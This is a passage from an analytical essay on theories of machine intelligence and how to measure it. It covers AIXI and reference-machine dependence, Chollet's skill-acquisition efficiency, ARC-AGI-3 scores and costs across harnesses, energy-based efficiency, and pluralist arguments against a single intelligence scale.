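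An agent could also get close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's moves for the first so many rounds in a look-up table, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Rewards far in the future count for so little that a long enough table brings the agent as close to AIXI's score as one likes. The agent would do almost no computation when it acted, but it would need an enormous memory. If it can receive ten different signals in each round, a table for twenty rounds needs more than 10²⁰ entries. No program can work out the correct entries for tables of every length, because AIXI is incomputable.

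Philosophers use look-up tables to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of problems. Someone who equates intelligence with computation could answer that the computation went into making the table.

Leike and Hutter's result also means that there is no highest-scoring agent among those a computer can run. None can match AIXI's score, but some come arbitrarily close, so for each one there is another that scores higher.

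### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A pattern that takes one short command in one language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter's measure is partly protected from this dependence, because any universal computer can imitate any other by running a fixed extra program. Changing the reference machine can therefore lengthen the shortest programs by at most a constant number of bits.

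A constant can still reverse a ranking. Suppose that on a different reference machine the first environment in the toy case takes three bits and the third takes one. No program's length has changed by more than two bits, but the weights are now 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Agent B, which was clearly behind, now scores 0.625 to agent A's 0.2625, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that without further restrictions on the machine, the effect is not guaranteed to be minor, even for AIXI.

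Their main construction is a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one special environment, where the agent loses all future reward as soon as it departs from some fixed policy, such as doing nothing. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this environment looks just like the ordinary ones, so AIXI never gets evidence against it. AIXI risks departing from the policy only when it expects almost no reward from following it. For example, if the task is to predict a series of zeros and ones and the policy gets every third digit right, AIXI can keep following the policy even though random guesses would be right about half the time.

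AIXI built with one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Conversely, for any policy a computer can follow, there is a measure on which that policy scores almost as high as AIXI. On one such measure, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a case in which the starting weights prevent AIXItl from taking any action.

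Leike and Hutter show that ranking agents by dominance alone, without weights, also fails when the range includes every computable environment. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that policy does and penalizes anything else. No agent therefore dominates any other, and the weights determine the entire ranking.

Another objection to Legg and Hutter's measure relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no method does better than any other on average if all possible problems count equally. They reply that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence because their weights are unequal. This is correct, but it means that a ranking is possible only because simple environments get more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's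 razor as a reason for these weights.

An obvious reply is to allow only natural reference machines, since Leike and Hutter regard the ones in their proofs as unnatural, but it is hard to say which machines are natural. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they can imitate each other, but the mathematics turned out to have no solution. Another proposal accepts a machine only if it and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. This test could still accept the machine that makes AIXI stick to a policy until its expected reward falls below a thousandth. That machine can imitate an ordinary one with about ten extra bits. An ordinary machine needs a program that describes the policy to imitate it in return, but the description is very short if the policy is "do nothing". The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

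Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, suggests using the laws of physics as the reference machine. All computers obey the same laws, so whoever does the measuring would no longer choose the machine. However, physicists can write these laws in different notations, and the proposal would need a reason to prefer one. Özkural also brings computation back in by asking how much time, energy and space a learner needs. Using an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations, he calculates that a search without prior knowledge could not be sure of finding a pattern whose shortest description exceeds about 400 bits.

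The other main remedy is to change the agent. AIXI gets stuck because it explores too little, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration can alleviate the problem. One agent that explores more approaches the best possible average reward whatever the reference machine. But Leike and Hutter warn that it has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this standard by falling into a trap where every option is equally bad, since no other choice would then do better. Leike and Hutter still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, though only relative to a reference machine.

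### Bennett's objection to disembodied minds

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the problem with reference machines comes from a deeper mistake, which he calls computational dualism, after Descartes's division of a person into mind and body. AI theorists, he argues, treat software as a mind that acts on the world through hardware, but software is only a state of the hardware. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so no one can say how intelligent the program is by itself.

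Defenders of universal intelligence have a fairly good answer to part of Bennett's objection. Their agent can be a whole physical system, such as a robot or a person, so the score covers software and hardware together. The objection therefore counts more against claims about ideal programs such as AIXI than against comparisons of existing machines. The score still depends on a reference machine, though, because weighting the environments requires one.

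Bennett instead treats the mind as part of its environment. A system can express only a limited set of true-or-false statements about the world, which he calls its vocabulary. It learns by looking for a policy that fits the examples it has seen. When several policies fit, Bennett recommends the weakest, the one that rules out the least. Suppose a new waiter has seen three customers with red tickets get soup. "Red tickets get soup" and "red tickets get soup and blue tickets get nothing" both fit these examples. The first is weaker because it leaves open what blue tickets get. Bennett argues that the weakest policy that fits the examples has the best chance of working on new tasks. On his view, intelligence is the ability to generalise from few examples, and its upper limit depends on the vocabulary as well as the policy.

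Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. But equal likelihood is also a choice of weights, and someone who expects simple patterns to be more likely need not accept it. Bennett also points out that no finite system can reach his upper limit, and concludes that AI of human generality will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. The limit alone doesn't support "safer", because a machine could be far below it and still be far more intelligent than people.

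### Comparing agents by vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, ranks agents without giving them scores. He treats environments as voters, each voting for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. He defends ignoring the margin by noting that every environment has an otherwise identical counterpart with all its rewards multiplied by 10,000. In the toy case, B would beat A by two votes to one, whatever the weights.

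Majority voting can produce cycles, however. Suppose one environment ranks three agents A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no agent is the most intelligent. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that other voting rules have problems too. Two reasonable conditions are that a rule respects unanimous preferences and that its ranking of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. With finitely many voters and at least three candidates, the only rules that meet both conditions let a single voter decide the whole ranking.

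Performance in a single environment would be a poor test of intelligence. Alexander proves that for any agent in a given environment, there is another agent that ignores everything it observes, repeats a fixed list of actions and earns exactly the same reward.

With infinitely many environments, Arrow's conditions no longer force a dictatorship. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which divides all sets of environments into winning and losing blocs. The overlap of any two winning blocs is also a winning bloc. So if agent A beats B on a winning bloc and B beats C on a winning bloc, A beats C on their overlap, and the ranking can't contain a cycle. Any two agents are either ranked or tied.

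The result shows that agents can be totally ordered without numerical scores, but it is of little help in finding out which agent ranks first. Suitable ultrafilters provably exist, but no one can write one down, and different ones may rank the same agents differently. By definition, no finite set of environments can be a winning bloc, so no number of actual tests would settle the ranking. On Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, a few simple environments can account for most of the score. Alexander describes his comparison as a rather monolithic approximation to real intelligence, which is not monolithic.

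### Tests that run on a clock

Tests designed for people don't solve the problem of testing machines. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), Sanghi and Dowe ran simple programs on standard IQ tests in 2003 and got results similar to a person's. This is good evidence that an IQ score means something different for a program, since a person with that score can do many things the programs couldn't.

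A practical test can only approximate universal intelligence either way, because a computer can calculate it only in the limit (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*). In 2007, Legg and Hutter proposed testing an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a complexity measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure to grade letter series in an earlier test, the C-Test. For example, the series a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the C-Test only asks the subject to spot patterns, while success in the world also requires action.

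Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later proposed an "anytime" test, which uses environments the subject can act in. They intended it for people, other animals and machines. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) explains that the test adapts to the subject and that the examiner can stop it at any moment, though longer tests give more accurate results. The first results were disappointing, and the paper concludes that the prototype does not measure intelligence properly. It attributes this to what the prototype measures, and doesn't conclude from the results that a test for all kinds of subject is impossible.

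In a timed test, the agent's speed can matter again, depending on whether the examiner scores per round or per minute. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a round but takes ten seconds to choose each action, while another earns 0.6 and takes one second. The slower agent does better per round, but in a minute it earns 5.4 and the faster one earns 36. On hardware ten times as fast, the slower agent would earn 54 a minute and take the lead, although it would make exactly the same choices.

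## The view that intelligence is efficiency

People who equate intelligence with efficiency think that if two systems reach the same result, the one that used fewer resources is more intelligent. They would deny that the slow agent in the timed test became more intelligent when it overtook its rival by moving to faster hardware, because it made the same choices as before and each choice still took as many operations. Kurzweil counts a machine's operations towards its intelligence, and Legg and Hutter ignore them, but on this view they can count against it. However, operations are only one kind of resource, and the two best-developed versions of this view are mainly about others.

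### Learning a lot from a little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because its developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because she must have learned the game with abilities that she can also use for other things. A chess program may play well without having such abilities.

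Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, each task adds this amount to a system's score:

value of the task × skill reached × GD / (P + E)

The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. The three letters all depend on the shortest program that does the task well enough. P, the system's priors, is the share of that program that the system contains before it starts to learn. E, its experience, is the relevant new information it receives while learning, relative to the program's length. If a fast learner gets everything useful from the first ten of a hundred lessons, only those ten count against it, while all hundred count against a slow learner that needs them.

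Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution program still missing, given the system's priors and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule is that only positive numbers are "true", but the next number, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores every example and copies the label of the nearest one would have got this right. Legg and Hutter reward a preference for simple explanations, while Chollet thinks that a system must give up some simplicity to prepare for surprises.

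As an invented example, suppose three systems reach the same skill on a task, with value and skill both set to 1.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ready-made program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ready-made program scores zero, however well it performs, because it has nothing left to work out.

The formula has no term for computation, so the fast learner would keep its score even if it performed a billion times as many operations as the slow one. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but he thought efficient use of information was the most useful target for AI research at the time. As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the score exactly.

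Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all agents on one absolute scale. His measure is relative to a range of tasks, and he recommends tasks that matter to people. He sees no reason to think that human efficiency is an upper limit, so a machine could be more intelligent than a person on his measure. But he considers a comparison fair only if both systems can learn the same tasks and reach the same level of skill. This makes the measure hard to apply to a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which could do things that people in practice can't learn to do.

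*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it is all we intuitively mean by the word. This doubt seems reasonable, because a retired mathematician who learns slowly but reasons very well with what she already knows is still intelligent in the ordinary sense.

### Coping with too little

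Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. He argues that an intelligent system has limited speed and memory, can face new tasks at any moment with limited time for each, and can't restrict what those tasks will be about. For example, a cook whose oven breaks half an hour before her guests arrive has no recipe for the situation and can't consider every possible dinner, but she still has to serve a meal.

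For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. By computation he means following a predetermined procedure from input to output. A pocket calculator works this way, and it has a correct procedure for every sum it accepts and enough time to carry it out. An intelligent machine would still run on such procedures, but would combine small steps differently for each problem, depending on its experience and the time available.

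Wang's definition makes scarce resources a condition of intelligence. He doesn't divide results by resources, so he doesn't rank a system as more intelligent for having a smaller budget. Legg and Hutter reject resource limits as part of the definition. Wang objects that all the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

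Wang counts a change as adaptive if it makes sense given past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the change makes things worse. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call animals or human experts intelligent. Otherwise, it would be hard to rank two systems that both adapt sensibly when one succeeds far more often.

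Wang's definition also affects what superintelligence could be. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, he accepts that machines may well overtake people. If intelligence is a set of principles that people understand well enough to build into a machine, the machine may be more powerful than people at some problems, but he thinks it will remain comprehensible. That does not follow, because someone can know exactly how a chess program searches for moves and still be unable to predict its next one.

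### Perfect answers without learning

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that gives sensible answers for an hour without working anything out. Its programmers have listed every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which the machine's replies are sensible. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else.

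No one could build the full list of possible conversations. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation uses about 100 sentences, so there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is using it to test a definition.

Chollet's formula gives a score of zero to a machine that converses by looking up its answers in a table, because its priors contain every answer. Wang would also deny that it is intelligent, since its ability never changes. Legg and Hutter don't object to look-up tables, but they would give this machine a low score because a table for conversation alone would earn little reward in their other environments. Someone who equates intelligence with computation could credit the computation used to make the table. A pluralist could say that the machine has the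 ability to converse but not the ability to learn.

One could try to exclude Block's machine by adding a condition about efficiency. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to prevent an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a problem multiplies the work. In Block's machine, each further sentence multiplies the length of the list by up to 10¹⁵. Block answers that such a condition concerns how a system produces its answers, and he wanted to show that this matters. The condition is also ambiguous. If an intelligent system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because they may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a version of his machine might pass a short test. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

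Block's second example is a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and so answers as she would. It needs no list, and the same equipment could run for an hour or a decade, so there need not be a combinatorial explosion. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either. But Chollet's formula gives it the same score as the person, because it starts with the same relevant knowledge and learns from the same experience. A measure that also counted operations would rank it far below her. The first example therefore calls for dividing by prior knowledge, and the second for dividing by computation.

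### Scores and costs on the ARC tests

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with, such as that objects hold together and that small numbers can be added. Each task is different, so practice should help little. But the score was the share of tasks solved, regardless of how much computation the test-taker used.

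ARC Prize, which now runs the tests, publishes costs beside scores. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports results on a newer version made up of small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover without instructions. ARC Prize ran Astra, a 2026 model, with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test. The table gives Astra's score and the cost of the whole run at each setting for reasoning effort.

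| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

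With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total.

The Provider Adapter runs also cost about a quarter less at the maximum reasoning setting than with no reasoning, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves when it reasoned before moving. So a system can use more computation on each decision and still use less on the whole task.

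A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software around it. TNW, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain for Sol from retaining its reasoning and condensing conversations. An efficiency score therefore describes a model together with its harness, which is similar to Bennett's argument that no program has a level of intelligence by itself.

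ARC Prize also counts actions, which are closer to what Chollet means by experience. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and accepts that on this measure it no longer does. It doesn't claim that Astra can learn every skill a person can as efficiently as a person does, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

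### Ability per watt and per joule

Energy is an appealing denominator for measuring efficiency because brains and chips both use it, and nobody has to decide what counts as an operation. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) defines two efficiency measures for AI models that answer questions. Accuracy per watt divides a system's average accuracy by the power it draws. Accuracy per joule divides it by the energy used, which also depends on how long the system draws that power.

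Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule can rank systems differently. Suppose two systems each answer 80% of questions correctly. One draws 100 watts for ten seconds per question, using 1,000 joules, and the other draws 200 watts for two seconds, using 400 joules. The first has twice the accuracy per watt, but the second has two and a half times the accuracy per joule.

Either ratio can also favour a very poor system. A one-watt chip that guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions has an accuracy of 0.5 per watt, while a system that gets 90% right at 20 watts has 0.045. Chollet's requirement that only systems with the same level of skill be compared on efficiency would rule this out. Both energy measures also leave out the energy used to train the model.

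### Which costs to count

ARC Prize estimates that a brain uses about 20 watts, so the electricity for one attempted game would cost about 0.067 cents. Astra's run at the maximum setting cost $17,332, which would power a brain for about 26 million games. This comparison overstates the gap, because Astra's price presumably also covers chips, staff and profit. But even if electricity were only 1% of the price, that money would power a brain for about 260,000 games, far more than the test requires. So although Astra uses actions more efficiently than the typical player, it almost certainly uses energy less efficiently.

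Including the resources used for learning can change the efficiency ranking again. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 4,400 kilowatt-hours in its first 25 years, which would cost about $880 at ARC Prize's electricity price. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP over those 25 years. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would have used over a hundred times as much. However, a company can train a model once and run many copies, while each person has to learn separately. If the company runs a million copies, the training comes to 10²⁰ FLOP per copy, about 1/8,000 of what the brain performs in 25 years.

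A person also starts with what evolution has given her. If we count all the computation that life performed before she was born, which is enormous by some estimates, she is far less efficient than the model. But the model learned largely from what people wrote, so some of that computation should count toward its total too. Wang avoids this problem by counting only adaptation within a single system's lifetime, which treats evolution as a different process from intelligence.

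Chollet replies that a fair comparison has to control for priors, the knowledge a system starts with. He says testers should list the knowledge a test assumes and compare only systems that start with roughly that knowledge. They should consider how much relevant information evolution passed on, not how much computation it took to find. A student likewise benefits from what a textbook contains, however long it took to write. Chollet thinks that people inherit fairly little such knowledge, because evolution can encode stable facts about the world in genes only slowly. He also thinks that they share most of it with other primates.

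This works well for knowledge about objects and numbers, but less well for the ability to learn. Chollet says that inborn learning strategies are part of intelligence, so a test shouldn't control for them. A person therefore gets full credit for a way of learning that evolution produced. Astra may have acquired its way of learning new games in training. If Astra's training is comparable to human evolution, Astra deserves the same credit, and it learns these games more efficiently than the typical player. If training instead counts as experience, everything relevant that Astra learned in it belongs in the denominator, and nobody knows how much that is.

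## The view that intelligence has no single scale

Kurzweil, Legg and Hutter, and Chollet disagree about what to measure, but each assigns an agent a single number. Pluralists object to this because they hold that intelligence consists of many abilities, and that any overall score depends on someone's decision about how much each ability should count. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue on these grounds against what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a line from less to more intelligent.

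### No neutral way to weight abilities

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they don't think it leads to a score. To get one, someone has to sort all the possible tasks into types, give each type a weight and combine the results, and they see no way to do this that isn't arbitrary. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

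Suppose two agents take tests of language, navigation and planning, each marked out of ten. Agent A scores 9, 3 and 6, and agent B scores 5, 8 and 5, so both total 18. A leads by 27 to 23 if language counts double, but B leads by 26 to 21 if navigation does. Someone who needs a translator has a reason to give language more weight, and someone who needs a mountain guide has a reason to give navigation more weight, but neither reason is about which agent is more intelligent.

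Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. If she splits language into reading and writing, and each agent gets its old language score on both, A again leads by 27 to 23. A more complicated formula doesn't avoid the problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider one that gives a low overall score to any system that fails badly at an important type of task. If the overall score is an agent's worst result, B beats A by 5 to 3, but the tester still has to decide which tasks are important enough to include. Legg and Hutter get their weights from a rule instead of a personal judgement, but those weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

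Many people would choose the weights according to what matters for human thought. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this standard changes over time, since people stopped treating chess as a peak of intellect once machines had mastered it. It also favours whatever humans are good at. People learn languages easily, but they have little working memory, do arithmetic slowly and soon forget what they have learned. They also achieve their goals in few environments, and are about as helpless in the deep sea as a self-driving car is at a chess tournament.

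The choice of weights would matter much less if abilities rose and fell together, because an agent ahead on one test would then usually be ahead on the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that abilities do this, partly because of the work of Howard Gardner, a psychologist who thinks that people have several distinct intelligences. Whether they are right depends on evidence about abilities, not on the argument about weights.

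### Whether people are general

Some pluralists also deny that human intelligence is general. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) compares the idea of a scale of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution with people on the top rung. He considers bacteria and cockroaches as evolved as people because they have reproduced successfully for just as long. He also thinks nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at other things. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

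The comparison with evolution doesn't support this conclusion, because a cheetah and a tortoise have equally long evolutionary histories and the cheetah is still faster. Kelly's better argument is that zoologists have many measures for different kinds of animal thinking but none that covers them all.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They say evolution gave people the skills they needed to survive, and that people do poorly outside that range. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but is good only by human standards, since he is far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. This example shows less than they claim. Generality concerns how many things a person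 can learn, not how well they do them compared with a machine, and Carlsen learned chess even though evolution had not prepared him for it.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and one of the paper's authors, had already argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people "suck" at chess because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximately universal computers, which could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory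 and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis's argument resembles Deutsch's claim that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

Both sides can be right, as shown by rules that assign "yes" or "no" to every combination of answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. Ten questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, so a patient person could memorize any such rule. Forty questions have about a trillion, and most of the possible rules have no description much shorter than a complete list of the assigned answers. No one could learn one of those rules in a lifetime, but a person with unlimited time and memory could. However, hardly anyone would need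 to learn a rule without any pattern.

Hassabis and LeCun therefore agree that finite minds specialise, and disagree mainly about whether the human range is wide enough to be called "general". Neither position provides a scale of intelligence, and a mind could be general in Hassabis's sense without having an overall score.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a mathematical argument against general intelligence, based on the no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, roughly, no method beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Critics have also used it against universal intelligence.

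For example, suppose a predictor sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences. Two of them begin with 0, 0, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so either guess is right for one sequence and wrong for the other. The same is true for each of the other three starting pairs. Every method therefore gets exactly four of the eight sequences right, whether it repeats the last digit, reverses it or always guesses 1.

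If this average described the world people live in, it would rule out not just general intelligence but any benefit from learning from experience, and no one could predict tomorrow's weather better than by tossing a coin. The average includes every possible problem, and almost none of these have a pattern. Of all the sequences of 1,000 binary digits, fewer than one in 500 can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. The rest contain almost nothing a predictor could learn.

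The real world has many patterns. Suppose that in some place the weather is either sunny or rainy, and each kind of day is followed by another of the same kind nine times out of ten. Predicting the same weather as the day before is then right 90% of the time, and predicting the opposite is right 10% of the time. Other patterns help with many tasks. For example, objects fall in a kitchen for the same reason they fall on a building site. Under the theorem, one method can be better than another on all problems that share such patterns.

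Goldfeder and colleagues partly accept this, because they take the core of the theorem to be that better performance requires assumptions about the type of problem. The theorem leaves open how many useful tasks a single set of assumptions can cover.

They also have a more practical argument, which they present as a restatement of the theorem. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This is a separate argument, since the theorem holds however much energy a system has. It also assumes that work on one task does little for the others, but someone who learns to read can use that skill in law, cooking and chemistry.

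Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training a system on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but say it can also make the system worse when the tasks compete for its capacity. They expect an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at predicting those structures than a specialist such as AlphaFold. They allow an exception for a system that sends each problem to the right specialised part. This exception matters because such a system would be general as a whole even if every part of it was narrow.

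Kelly makes a similar argument when he says that a Swiss army knife does many things fairly well but none very well. Both arguments compare a general machine with a specialised machine that has the same resources, but a superintelligence only has to beat people. Suppose a machine has a thousand times a person's resources and divides them equally among a hundred unrelated tasks. On each task it has ten times the resources of a person who does nothing else. It would probably lose to a machine that put all of those resources into one task, but it could still beat every human specialist if it used its resources as well as people use theirs.

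Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace general intelligence as the goal of AI research with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure this intelligence by how fast the system learns. They don't define "useful", and Draw Owl's *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was*, a newsletter article about the paper, objects that this only moves the problem from generality to utility. Overall speed of learning also depends on how tasks are weighted. If one system learns languages in a day and maps in a week, and another does the reverse, someone has to decide which learns faster overall. Their definition also describes a machine that could overtake people at any human task, though perhaps not at all of them at once, so it offers little reassurance to someone who fears superintelligence.

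### Whether different minds do the same tasks

Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow comparisons on a single task and object only to combining the results. Some pluralists go further. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast them with realists, who think that one universal process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that scientists can discover it, and that systems rank by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. Oldenburg and colleagues offer a rubric for telling which view a researcher holds, since few researchers state one. These are some of its entries in simplified form:

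| Topic | Realist | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Combines scores from different domains | Keeps each domain separate |
| "X is more intelligent than Y" | Accepts the comparison | Rejects it as a category error |
| Larger models do better on tests | Progress towards general intelligence | Optimisation for particular tests |
| Models fail at some tasks | An engineering problem, or too little data | A fundamental mismatch with human thought |
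| Main concern about AI | General AI | Near-term harms in particular settings |

The rubric also has a middle column because many researchers hold mixed views. Someone might believe in a universal process but test each domain separately because no good overall measure exists yet. On comparisons, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would be in the middle column, which includes claims such as "more intelligent at task T".

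Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the stronger form of pluralism with desert ants. An ant tracks how far and in which directions it has walked, and uses this to calculate the way home. This works well in a featureless desert but would do badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that ants and people both solve the problem of planning a path, but by different methods. A strong pluralist replies that "planning a path" is a category that human observers impose on the ant, which has a different problem because it has a different body and environment. If this is right, we can't even say that one agent navigates better than another, because they may not share a single task of navigation.

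This view is hard to accept for tasks with a definite result. A grandmaster and a chess program can be compared by which of them wins, even if they think about the game differently. Likewise, a robot courier and a human courier can be compared by whether they reach the same address on time.

Oldenburg and colleagues admit that strong pluralism also has a drawback. If every way of thinking that suits its environment counts as intelligence, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word "loses discriminatory power". They suggest asking instead how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its environment and how innovative it is compared with others. The question about danger may matter most to someone who worries about superintelligence, but Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that danger is hard to assess in a machine if no measure that makes sense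 to people applies to it.

### Superiority without a scale

The argument about weights does not apply when one agent dominates another. Suppose two more agents, C and D, take the tests of language, navigation and planning.

| Agent | Language, navigation, planning | Total with equal weights | Language double | Navigation double | Planning double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 6 | 18 | 27 | 21 | 24 |
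| B | 5, 8, 5 | 18 | 23 | 26 | 23 |
| C | 9, 9, 4 | 22 | 31 | 31 | 26 |
| D | 10, 9, 9 | 28 | 38 | 37 | 37 |

D does at least as well as every other agent on each test, and better on at least one, so it comes first under any positive weights. Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each test, so in Stevens's terms, an ordinal scale for each ability is enough. If the tester decided that a 10 in language was worth 1,000 points, the totals would change but D would still dominate the others.

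C doesn't dominate A, because it is worse at planning. But A ranks above C only if planning counts more than three times as much as navigation. A ranking can therefore be fairly secure without dominance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on something like this when they say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

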